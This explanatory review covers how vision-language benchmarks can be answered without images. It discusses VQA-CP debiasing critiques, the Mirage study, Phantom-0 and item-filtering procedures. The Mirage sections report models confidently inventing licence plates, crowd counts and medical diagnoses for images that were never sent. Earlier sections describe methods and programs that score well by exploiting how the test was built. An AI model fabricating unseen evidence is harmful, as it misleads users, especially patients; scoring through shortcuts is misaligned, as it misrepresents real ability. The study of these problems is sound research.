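| 1 | 210 | 140 / 70 | 0 / 210 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 / 30 | 0 / 90 |

A model that always answers "2" scores 40% on the random split and 0% on the other, while a model that counts should ideally do equally well on both. The counting model can still learn the word "1" from other types of question, because the procedure tries to ensure that words in the test set also appear in training. The real sets separate answers a little less cleanly than the example because the ten annotators often disagreed, so a few of them may have answered "1" to a question in the "2" group.

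Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tried did much worse on the new split. These are the results for the second version of the dataset:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Basic model with image | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

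The basic model scored barely higher than the question-only one, so it had mostly been relying on the training answers even though it had access to the image. Stronger networks had the same problem. In *On Modality Bias Recognition and Reduction*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested a later model, LXMERT, whose accuracy fell from 73.06% on VQA v2 to 51.78% on VQA-CP v2. They also found that models' wrong answers tended to follow the answer proportions in the training set.

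MCB's drop of 23 points does not measure the share of questions it had answered without using the picture, because a model could use the picture a great deal during ordinary testing and still do badly here. In the example, training contains 600 "how many" questions and the answer is never "1". A model trained on them learns that "1" is a wrong answer to such questions, and this may override the evidence in the picture.

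Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the picture from working out what kind of answer the question calls for. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against 24.96% for SAN, the model they built it from. On the ordinary VQA v2, it scored almost 4 points lower than SAN. Nearly all of its gain on VQA-CP v2 came from yes-or-no questions, where it scored 57.99% against SAN's 38.35%. On the large "other" category, it beat SAN by less than half a point.

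### Debiasing methods

VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to stop models relying on language priors. Several of these methods train a second, question-only model alongside the main one. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), the second model predicts an answer from the question type, and the training loss is computed on the two models' combined prediction. The main model therefore gains little by learning what can be predicted from the question type. Only the main model is used at test time. This method, Learned-Mixin, raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by about 9 points, and adding a term to the loss raised it by another 3. *RUBi* (2019) uses its question-only model to adjust the weight of each training question according to how easy it is to answer from the text. It reports large gains on VQA-CP v2 and competitive accuracy on VQA v2.

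Two other methods, HINT and SCR, use records of which parts of a picture people found relevant to a question, and penalise a model when other parts have more influence on its answer. If they work as intended, the model should answer correctly more often because it relies on the relevant parts of the picture.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested that explanation by giving the methods bad guidance. With the human records, HINT raised a standard model from 40.1% to 48.2% on VQA-CP v2. The model reached 48.0% with the records inverted to point to the irrelevant parts, and 48.1% with random importance scores. Under the same three conditions, SCR reached 49.1%, 49.2% and 49.1%. The differences between good and bad guidance were not statistically significant for either method.

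Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra penalties weakened the models' learned preference for common training answers. "No" is the more common answer to yes-or-no questions in the training set, but "yes" is more common in the test set, so any weakening of this preference improves test accuracy. HINT's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes-or-no questions, but only from 47.2% to 47.5% on "other" questions. Its accuracy on the training questions fell by 10 points. To test their explanation, they tried a penalty that ignores the images and pushes the model's score for every answer towards zero. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

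This is strong evidence about where the gains came from, but the human records did have some effect. HINT's sensitivity to image regions matched human judgements better with real records than with false ones, though the match was still poor. In only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's, the most influential region was among the three that people had marked as most relevant.

### Scoring well by knowing how the test was made

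In the worked example, somebody who knew how the sets were made could rule out "2" and "3" because they are common in training, guess "1" every time and score 70%. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a similar strategy works on the real dataset, where the answers to each question type that are common in training are rare in the test set and vice versa. Their program picks answers at random but favours those that were rare in training. It ignores the picture and everything in the question after the first few words. It scored 83.25% on yes-or-no questions and 49.30% on number questions, better than every published method they compared it with. On "other" questions, which have far more possible answers, it scored almost zero.

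Few researchers set out to write a program that reverses the training answers, but Teney and colleagues argued that the usual way of running experiments led to similar results. VQA-CP has no official validation set, the separate data researchers normally use to choose a method's settings, so most researchers chose the settings that did best on the test set. A method with an adjustable strength can then end up reversing the training answers, even if nobody designed it to do that.

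They demonstrated this with their own method, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer when a question is paired with a random picture. At the penalty strength that maximised its overall test score, the method reached 55.37%, higher than any other in their comparison. But accuracy on 8,000 questions held back from the training set fell from 64.73% to 54.24%.

Most papers would not have revealed this because, to check that a method did no harm under ordinary conditions, researchers trained a fresh copy on VQA v2 and tested it there. Yes and no are much more balanced in VQA v2, so a method that reverses the training answers has little imbalance to reverse. In that check, the same method seemed to lower the score by less than 3 points.

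The method in *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) scored 91.15% on yes-or-no questions in VQA-CP v2, but 82.51% when trained and tested on VQA v2. Better use of the picture would not obviously make a model more accurate when the distribution of answers changes between training and testing than when it stays the same. On number questions in VQA-CP v2, the method scored 13.03%, about the same as an ordinary model.

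The critique shows that a model can score high on VQA-CP without using the image, but some debiasing methods may still have helped. On "other" questions, where reversing the priors helps much less, the stronger version of Learned-Mixin scored 46.97%, compared with 43.95% for Teney and colleagues' ordinary model. Their own method, at a lower strength, reached 45.99% with only a small loss on the held-back questions, which they took as a sign of real improvement. This evidence makes gains of 2 or 3 points plausible, but the overall scores had suggested much larger ones. Teney and colleagues recommended that researchers keep using VQA-CP but concentrate on "other" questions and test one trained model under both conditions.

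### How the field responded

*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) is the nearest thing to a reply to the criticism of RUBi. Corentin Dancette and Rémi Cadène, who had worked on RUBi, wrote it with Matthieu Cord and one of the method's critics, Damien Teney. The paper largely accepts the criticism and extends it by looking for shortcuts that VQA-CP misses.

Researchers searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from a few words in the question and a few objects in the picture. One such rule is to answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training questions it covers. The search found about 1.12 million rules, and around 90% of them combined words with objects. A model that follows these combined rules uses the picture, so removing the picture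 would lower its score, but it doesn't work out what the question means. One question in the validation set is about the sport field in the background of a photograph with a racket in it. The correct answer is soccer, but two models given the photograph answered tennis, as the rule would, and a question-only model answered baseball.

Dancette and colleagues then tested existing models on the questions for which the rules give a wrong answer. Accuracy was much lower on these questions, and most debiasing methods gave no significant improvement. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result on nine test sets, each built around a different kind of shortcut. The stronger version of Learned-Mixin helped on only a few of them. To avoid the problem with VQA-CP, Si, Meng and colleagues kept the training data in its natural proportions and used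 rare cases for the tests.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) defends methods that guide a model towards the relevant part of the picture. These methods assume that the model's visual input contains the relevant information, but it often doesn't, because the networks that convert pictures into numbers miss or misidentify objects. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, the methods worked much better. This could help explain why true and false guidance did equally well in the earlier experiments, but it doesn't show that the gains reported at the time came from better use of the picture.

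### From a shortcut in the data to a shortcut in a model

Counting answers is enough to show that a shortcut exists. If "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions of one type, any model that has learned this can score 41% on them without using the image. But the count is the same for every model, so it can't show whether a particular model uses the shortcut. In this history, the evidence about models came from testing them on questions where the shortcut fails. Even there, a model that wrongly answers "tennis" might have misread the background instead of using the shortcut.

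Balanced answer counts also don't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, only that one kind of shortcut is weaker. Answers in VQA v2 are much more balanced than in VQA v1 when questions are grouped by their first words, but VQA v2 still contains more than a million rules that a model could use as shortcuts.

*Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (2024) still used VQA-CP v2 as its main test for debiasing, and built on RUBi and other methods of that generation. The dataset is much less suitable for the general vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. The distribution of answers shifts between training and test only for a model trained solely on the VQA-CP training set, and current models learn from large mixtures of data. If the mixture includes the VQA v2 training set, the model has already been trained on many of the VQA-CP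 test questions and their answers, because Agrawal and colleagues built both the training and test sets of VQA-CP v2 from the training and validation sets of VQA v2. VQA v2 is still usable as an ordinary test of questions about photographs, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model does not rely on priors.

Newer work tends to cite the two datasets as early findings and to write new questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) writes new questions for 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks. The six smaller open models it tested answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them. The question-only model that Goyal and colleagues trained on VQA v2 had scored 43%. The questions and scoring differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits what Jabri and colleagues found when they moved their image-free model to another dataset: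 a score without images depends heavily on how much the model has learned from the benchmark's own questions.

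## Answering with the image removed

Today's general vision-language models can also answer a large share of the questions in many visual benchmarks without the images. Much of the recent work on this starts from *Mirage*, which Asadi and colleagues published in March 2026.

The researchers tested four leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three specialized ones, VQA-RAD (radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). In the blind runs, they sent the usual prompts without the images and didn't mention that they were missing. The prompts still included instructions to answer from the image and, on most of the multiple-choice benchmarks, to select exactly one option.

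Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and call the result the mirage score. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

### Subtracting chance

The mirage score treats lucky guesses as if the text had supplied the answer. All the VQA-RAD questions in this test were yes-or-no questions, for example. A model that scored 70% with the images and tossed a coin without them would have a mirage score of 71%, although the text had told it nothing. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies corrects for this:

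(blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (normal accuracy − chance)

On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions correctly without images (43.9%) and scored 65.5% with them. Its accuracy without images was therefore 67% of its accuracy with them. This ratio falls to 52% after subtracting 20 points from both accuracies to account for random guessing.

The table shows the same calculation for the nine model-benchmark pairs where Asadi and colleagues give exact blind counts. Chance is 25% on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro they used and 20% on the other two benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

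| Benchmark | Model | No images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
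| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

Across these nine pairs, the average falls from 63% to 47%. That is still high for a test of vision, but the drop undermines Asadi and colleagues' most striking claim, that in every pair they tested, accuracy without images was larger than the extra accuracy gained from the images. By their own counts, the claim fails for Gemini-3-Pro even before any correction. Without images, it scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and 32.1% on MicroVQA, and adding the images raised those scores by 39.9 and 36.7 points. (These counts come from a later part of the paper and may belong to a separate run, but in that case the claim failed when they repeated the test.) After subtracting chance, accuracy without images is larger than the gain from images in only five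 of the nine pairs.

The correction assumes that a model guesses when it can't work out the answer. If it declines to answer instead, its blind score can fall below chance, and the corrected ratio will be too low. This may partly explain why Gemini-3-Pro scored higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro on all three benchmarks with images but lower on all three without them.

A model can read the image even on questions it could have answered from the text, as model B did in the earlier example. Neither version of the ratio measures this, so the rest of the score should not be read as the images' contribution. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* (2026) read it that way when it reported that the image contributed only the remaining 20 to 30 percent of performance.

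### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues also measured how often models fail to point out that an image is missing. They wrote a set of 200 open-ended questions called Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. Each question, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", refers to an image that is not provided. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Responses that did neither counted as mirages.

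All the models Asadi and colleagues tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Most reached 90% to 100% when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Some invented details were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas license plate number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

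In another test, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each. They supplied no images, but the prompt falsely listed one image attachment. The model reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and its most common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. The test imitates fairly well a failed upload in which the software still reports an attachment, but it is weaker evidence of what happens without such a message. In the companies' own chat interfaces, models noticed the missing image more often unless the prompt included a similar line about attachments.

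The rates depend heavily on how researchers word the prompt and score the responses. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a test with blank, noisy and unrelated images that gives the judge nearly the same question. The basic prompt asks for a direct answer with no explanation, and for only the option letter if there are options. A model that follows these instructions can't mention that the image is blank, so its response will probably count as a mirage. When Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on blank and wrong images, a direct-answer instruction raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

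In a comparison with human labels for 420 responses, a version of the Phantom-0 judge running on a smaller model caught 96% of the mirages people had identified, but people agreed with only 48% of the mirages it reported. Many of its errors probably involved wrong images, which Phantom-0 doesn't include, so the Phantom-0 rates may be more accurate than these results suggest.

A high mirage rate is a serious safety problem, especially in medicine, but it doesn't measure how much a model relies on images when it has them. A model that describes an X-ray when none was provided may still base its answers on the image when there is one.

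### A text-only model trained on the benchmark's questions

A model can get much more from text after training on a benchmark's own questions, as shown by the small language model that outscored radiologists on ReXVQA. This benchmark has about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions and answers, then tested it on both the public test set and a private one. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

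This shows that regularities in ReXVQA's wording and answer options are enough for a top score. A high test score is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on the ReXVQA training set can read X-rays, even if its training included them.

The small model's score doesn't prove that the other models got their scores in the same way. They scored lower despite having the X-rays as well as the same questions, so they can't have used the text as fully. The comparison with radiologists is also limited, because radiologists haven't studied 100,000 earlier questions from the test, as the model had. The question-only model on VQA v1 had the same kind of advantage over people.

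Some evidence suggests that general models also learn patterns specific to particular benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark. They think the model had learned these patterns from public copies of the data. Another possible explanation is that the name indicated the field and the style of answer required.

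### Telling a model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. They ran GPT-5.1 without images on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, with and without an instruction that said the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess and write down its reason.

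The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. Without that instruction, it did better in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model operates in two ways. When it is told that there is no image, it answers cautiously and relies on obvious clues in the question. When it isn't told, it answers as if there were an image, and constructing a plausible one lets it use subtler patterns that it has learned. They present this as a hypothesis because they examined only the model's answers, not its internal workings.

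Simpler explanations fit the same scores. A model told that the evidence is missing may hedge or decline more often, which would lower its accuracy even if it had the same information. The extra instruction also contradicts the rest of the prompt, which still tells the model to use the image. In addition, the instruction asks for a written reason, which changes the task. Changes in wording can have large effects by themselves, as the benchmark names and the direct-answer instruction showed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need several wordings of each prompt, the same request for a reason in both conditions, a separate count of refusals, and more than one model.

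Like refusals, empty replies distort blind scores if a researcher marks them as wrong. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from ten benchmarks, GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of the questions, compared with 38.4% when the images were included. They had limited its output to 128 tokens, so the model may have reached that limit rather than declined to answer.

Under any of these explanations, a model asked to guess can miss questions that it would get right under the ordinary prompt, so a low score with the guessing prompt is weak evidence that a benchmark needs its images.

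### How models get the right answer

A model can answer correctly without the image if the wording reveals the answer, the wrong options are easy to rule out, or general knowledge is enough. It may also have memorized the test item or be using patterns in program-generated questions. The evidence for these explanations varies in quality.

Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) built *VMMU*, a benchmark of 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. They meant to keep only questions that need a diagram, chart or other picture. Yet five commercial models averaged 51.5% without the pictures, compared with 72.7% with them and a chance level of 25.9%. Gemini-3-Pro scored 64.0% without the pictures.

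They then sorted two models' blind responses by hand and with help from a language model. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of responses of that type and the second is how many of those were correct.

| Type of response | Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uses subject knowledge or rules out options | 63.1% (52.3% correct) | 77.8% (67.7% correct) |
| Guesses at random | 29.1% (36.3% correct) | 4.7% (25.2% correct) |
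| Claims to remember the question | 0% | 9.9% (54.2% correct) |
| The question didn't need the picture | 7.3% (77.8% correct) | 7.3% (94.1% correct) |

The sorting relies mostly on the explanations the models generated, which may not reflect how they produced their answers. Only the last row is based on the questions themselves.

The last row contains 185 questions that a model and human checkers judged answerable from the text alone. Gemini-3-Pro got almost all of them right without the picture. But they make up only 7% of the benchmark, so they can't explain most of the gap of about 26 points between blind accuracy and chance.

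A model can sometimes answer without the image by ruling out weak wrong options. The first row combines this with knowledge of the subject, so it doesn't show how much the options contribute. The clearest evidence comes from an older model by Jabri and colleagues, which scored about twice the chance level on Visual7W using only the answer options.

A newer medical benchmark suggests that better wrong options make questions harder to answer without the image. Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) generated the questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* from expert labels on CT and MRI scans. When a question asks which disease a scan shows, the wrong options are diseases of the same part of the body, so a model can't rule them out by matching the body part. Without the scans, several models scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, which is chance level. The same models scored clearly above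 chance on the medical questions in MMMU without the images. The two sets of questions differ in many other ways, so the options may not be the only reason.

The open-ended questions in RadImageNet-VQA were also hard to answer without the images. Models got 2% to 10% of them right, compared with 11.5% to 33% on two older radiology datasets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

Butsanets and colleagues go too far in concluding that their benchmark is free from linguistic shortcuts. They tested existing models without the scans but did not train a text-only model on the benchmark's questions, the test that revealed shortcuts in ReXVQA. Such a model could learn, for instance, which diseases are most common in each part of the body. Every multiple-choice question about disease includes the option "no pathology seen", and 28.1% of the scans are normal. If the questions are spread evenly over the scans, a model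 that always picks this option will be right slightly more often than chance. Some medical models tended to pick it when they had no scan.

Models with low blind accuracy can also do poorly when they have the scans. On the multiple-choice disease questions, the best of 12 models scored 47.1% with the scans and the worst scored 26.4%.

Scores from text-only models are good evidence of how much general knowledge helps when the image is removed. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, scored 46.2% on MMMU, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller vision-language model, scored 48.3% with the images. MMMU tests college subjects, so a language model that knows them has a large advantage. ChartQA asks about the contents of particular charts, which general knowledge doesn't include, and the same text-only model scored 1% on it.

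**Memorised test items.** Gemini-3-Pro flagged 253 of the VMMU questions as familiar. Dang and colleagues checked these against the original exams and confirmed 56, about 2% of the benchmark. Removing those 56 changed the average score with pictures by only 0.06 points. The model's flags are unreliable, since it answered barely half of the flagged questions correctly. Memorisation could still be common, because a model can reproduce a memorised answer without flagging the question. Dang and colleagues' conclusion that the blind scores do not reflect contamination therefore goes further than their evidence supports.

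**Patterns from machine-written questions.** Asadi and colleagues suggest that language models leave hidden biases in the questions they write, which other models can exploit. Their ReXVQA result is consistent with this, since Butsanets and colleagues describe the dataset as programmatic, meaning that software generated its questions. But the result doesn't show which patterns the text-only model learned. Some may come from medicine, such as how often certain findings occur together. A direct test would compare human-written and software-generated questions about the same X-rays.

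A model's answers without the picture can also help explain its mistakes. Dang and colleagues found that 42% of the models' wrong answers with the picture were the same as their answers without it. They interpret these as cases in which the model kept its prior answer despite seeing the picture. But with four options, two unrelated choices agree about a quarter of the time, and a model may also misread the picture in a way that leads to the same option.

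*Mirage Probes* (2026) uses a similar comparison to label ordinary responses as mirage-like, then looks for signs of the label inside the model. It treats the label as a proxy, because the output alone can't show whether a model given the image used it.

### Replacing the image with text

When a score falls without the image, the model may have needed the picture itself or only some information that a sentence could have supplied. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, separated these possibilities by testing eight open models on nine benchmarks under five conditions. The models got the original image, a caption, no image, a white image or random noise. InternVL3-14B wrote all the captions. These are some of the average scores, published in May 2026:

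| Benchmark | Task | With image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Describe a marked region | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| CountBench | Count objects | 78.6% | 9.5% |
| InfoVQA | Read an infographic | 66.0% | 16.9% |
| CLEVR | Reason about simple shapes | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| RealWorldQA | Answer questions about real scenes | 5.5% | 6.1% |

Scores without the image differ greatly between benchmarks, partly because of the answer format. A model can guess a letter on MMMU but is unlikely to guess the description of a region in RefCOCO. On RealWorldQA, the models got almost nothing right even with the image, so the lack of a drop without it is very weak evidence about whether the questions need it.

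In roughly a third of model-benchmark pairs, the models did at least as well with the caption as with the image. Fu and colleagues present this as a sign that many benchmarks barely require the image, but the caption contains information that another model took from the image. On CountBench, accuracy was nearly the same with the caption as with the image, and it collapsed without either. Answering the questions clearly requires information from the image, even though text can convey it.

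Captions fail when they omit or misstate the relevant detail. In one CLEVR scene, the caption described a small, partly hidden yellow object as apparently cylindrical or rounded, and the model that read the caption answered "cylinder". With the image, it correctly answered "cube".

Fu and colleagues also report that larger models depend less on images, and suggest that this is because larger language models have already learned more of the answers in training. Without the image, the smallest models lost 73–74% of their accuracy and the largest lost 68–70%. The explanation is plausible, but the trend is small, and it reverses on MMMU. There, the smallest model in each of the three families lost the smallest share of its accuracy without the image, or even gained accuracy. InternVL3.5-1B scored 27.3% with the pictures and about 35% without them, so the pictures seem to have interfered with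 its answers.

The Vision-Stripping Test, the method in *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, takes the idea of a caption further. Qwen3-8B, which never receives the image, always gives the final answer. The researchers change only the text about the image that it gets. In order, the conditions are:

- nothing
- plain text read from the image by software
- structured output, such as tables and page layout
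- a general caption
- a caption written for the question
- notes from a small vision-language model that can use several tools

On MMMU, accuracy rose from 46.2% with nothing in place of the image to 55.4% with a general caption and 63.0% with the notes. On ChartQA, it rose from 1% to 21% and then 33%. Plain text from the image didn't help on average, probably because the words and numbers in a chart mean little without their positions.

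The researchers also record the first condition in which each question is answered correctly. For MMMU, 46.2% of the questions were answered correctly with no information about the image, another 24.2% were answered correctly once some text about the image was provided, and 29.6% were never answered correctly. For ChartQA, 59% never were. The test therefore distinguishes questions that can be answered without the image from those that can be answered with a description of it, which a blind score can't do.

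This count includes a good deal of luck, however, because each new condition gives the model another attempt. On the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, plain text raised accuracy by only one point, from 31% to 32%, yet the table attributes 9% of the questions to it. The model must have got wrong about 8% of the questions that it had previously got right, so many of the 9% may be answers that changed between attempts. Some benchmarks also had small samples, and the uncertainty range for the 31% runs from about 23% to 41%.

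### Newer models

Blind scores on a benchmark from August 2026 were much lower than those in the Mirage study. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* tests knowledge of Polish language and culture with human-written questions, and nearly 30% of its images come from private collections. Its makers tested the questions on models without the images, and rewrote or removed any that the models could answer. The figures below are percentages, and random guessing would score 16.8%.

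| Model | With image | No image | Ratio | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 71.5 | 31.8 | 45 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B (thinking) | 66.8 | 28.5 | 43 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 27.9 | 42 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6 | 17.9 | 27 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 is an example of why the correction matters. By the raw ratio, it kept more than a quarter of its accuracy without the images, but its score without them was barely better than chance.

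Models can still answer some of the benchmark's questions from the text alone. A multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the right option in every rotation of the list, so random guessing would succeed only 0.4% of the time. Without the image, Qwen3.5 got 29.1% of these questions right, GPT-5.4 got 24.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 got only 4.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost the same as GPT-5.4 with images, so its lower score without them could as easily come from declining to answer more often as from needing the image more.

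The benefit of having the image can also vary widely between groups of models. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported a gain of about one point from images on MedXpertQA-MM in tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and two open models. In the Mirage study, Asadi and colleagues found that images raised accuracy on the same benchmark by 17 to 40 points. Ahmed and colleagues' limit on output length left little room for reasoning, while Asadi and colleagues ran their models in thinking mode, which may account for much of the difference. A small gain from images can therefore mean that the models couldn't use them, even on a benchmark where other models benefit a lot. None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4, and their blind scores can't be inferred from those of earlier models.

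## Filtering out questions that need no image

Models can answer many visual questions without the image. The most common fix is to give models only the text of each item and remove the items they answer correctly. Researchers hope that the remaining questions need their images. Whether they do depends on how many correct text-only answers it takes to remove an item, and the best-known procedures differ greatly on this.

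### Rules that require several models to agree

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, built a benchmark called MMStar from six older ones with 22,401 items in total. They gave eight language models only the text of each item and kept the items that no more than two models answered correctly, which left 11,607. From these, three experts chose 1,500 that they judged to need their images and to cover a range of skills and difficulty.

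Without images, Gemini Pro, one of the eight models used for filtering, averaged 42.4% on the six source benchmarks and 20.6% on MMStar, where random guessing gives 24.6%. Part of this drop is due to the filtering rule, since the eight models' average can't exceed 25% if at most two of them got each kept item right. Fourteen other text-only models, which weren't used for filtering, are a fairer check. They scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, but most were small, and some of the low scores came from refusals. With images, GPT-4V averaged 66.0% on the source benchmarks and 46.1% or 57.1% on MMStar, depending on the image resolution.

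*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) began with a similar filter. Four open language models answered each MMMU question ten times without the image. The models had to choose an option even if their response stated that the image was necessary. The researchers deleted any question that at least three of the four models each answered correctly more than five times. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 from each of 30 subjects. Experts added wrong options, usually raising the number of options from four to ten, and discarded 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. A further version puts the whole question inside a screenshot or photograph.

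| Version | Random guessing | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (validation set) | 22.1% | 69.1% |
| After the filter, four options | 24.9% | 64.7% |
| Ten options | 12.8% | 54.0% |
| Question inside the image | 12.4% | 49.7% |

GPT-4o scored only 4.4 points lower after the filter, and another 10.7 points lower when the number of options rose from four to ten. Some of that second drop occurs because guesses succeed less often with more options. If a model guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 64.7% with four options means that it answered about 53% of the questions without guessing, and 54.0% with ten options means about 49%.

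MMGist, which Yuan and colleagues published in June 2026, started from the 23,250 items in the 18 benchmarks it audited. Five models from different companies answered every item eight times without the image. Their average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. With the same correction for guessing, those scores correspond to knowing about 56% and 37% of the answers.

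Yuan and colleagues deleted an item if the five models' average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 items (40.7%) and left 13,785. Another filter removed 4,954 items that twelve models with images almost always got right, and a third removed 1,569 that human reviewers confirmed as flawed, for example because the official answer was wrong. The final benchmark has 7,262 items, including 96.0% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, but only 15.7% of MMMU.

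After filtering, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, from about 62% to 42%. Removing easy items lowers scores whatever made the items easy, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models had gained from items they could answer from the text alone. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full and filtered sets and the same top three. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the five models used for the text filter, fell four places, more than any other model. But Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, another of the five, rose two, so there is no sign that the filter consistently penalised the models it used.

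Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist separates models 78% better. Their measure divides the spread of the scores by the average score. The average fell by a third, while the spread grew by only about a fifth.

### One blind success is enough

*Mirage*, by Asadi and colleagues, proposes a much stricter procedure called B-Clean. It runs every model in the comparison without images, deletes each item that at least one of them gets right, and then tests the models with images on the remaining items. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted items and any public training set, then deletes any remaining items that model can answer. *Mirage* omits this step when applying B-Clean to three benchmarks. The arrows show each model's accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

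| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Items after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Removed | 77.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

MicroVQA lost the most, although its makers had already tried to remove text shortcuts. Biologists wrote the questions, and a language model turned them into multiple-choice items (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o scored 93% on the first drafts without the images, because many wrong options were vague or easy to rule out with general knowledge of biology. The researchers then used an automated system to rewrite the items.

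After cleaning, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues see the swaps as consistent with non-visual inference having partly inflated the original rankings. But the two models were then only about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, so the new order could easily be due to chance.

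The MMMU-Pro scores before and after cleaning may also come from different tests. Asadi and colleagues describe their version as having four options per question, but their three scores before cleaning match, to the decimal, the MMMU-Pro results that Willison lists for the same models on his blog. Those may be official scores, which average the results from the ten-option version and the version with the question inside the image.

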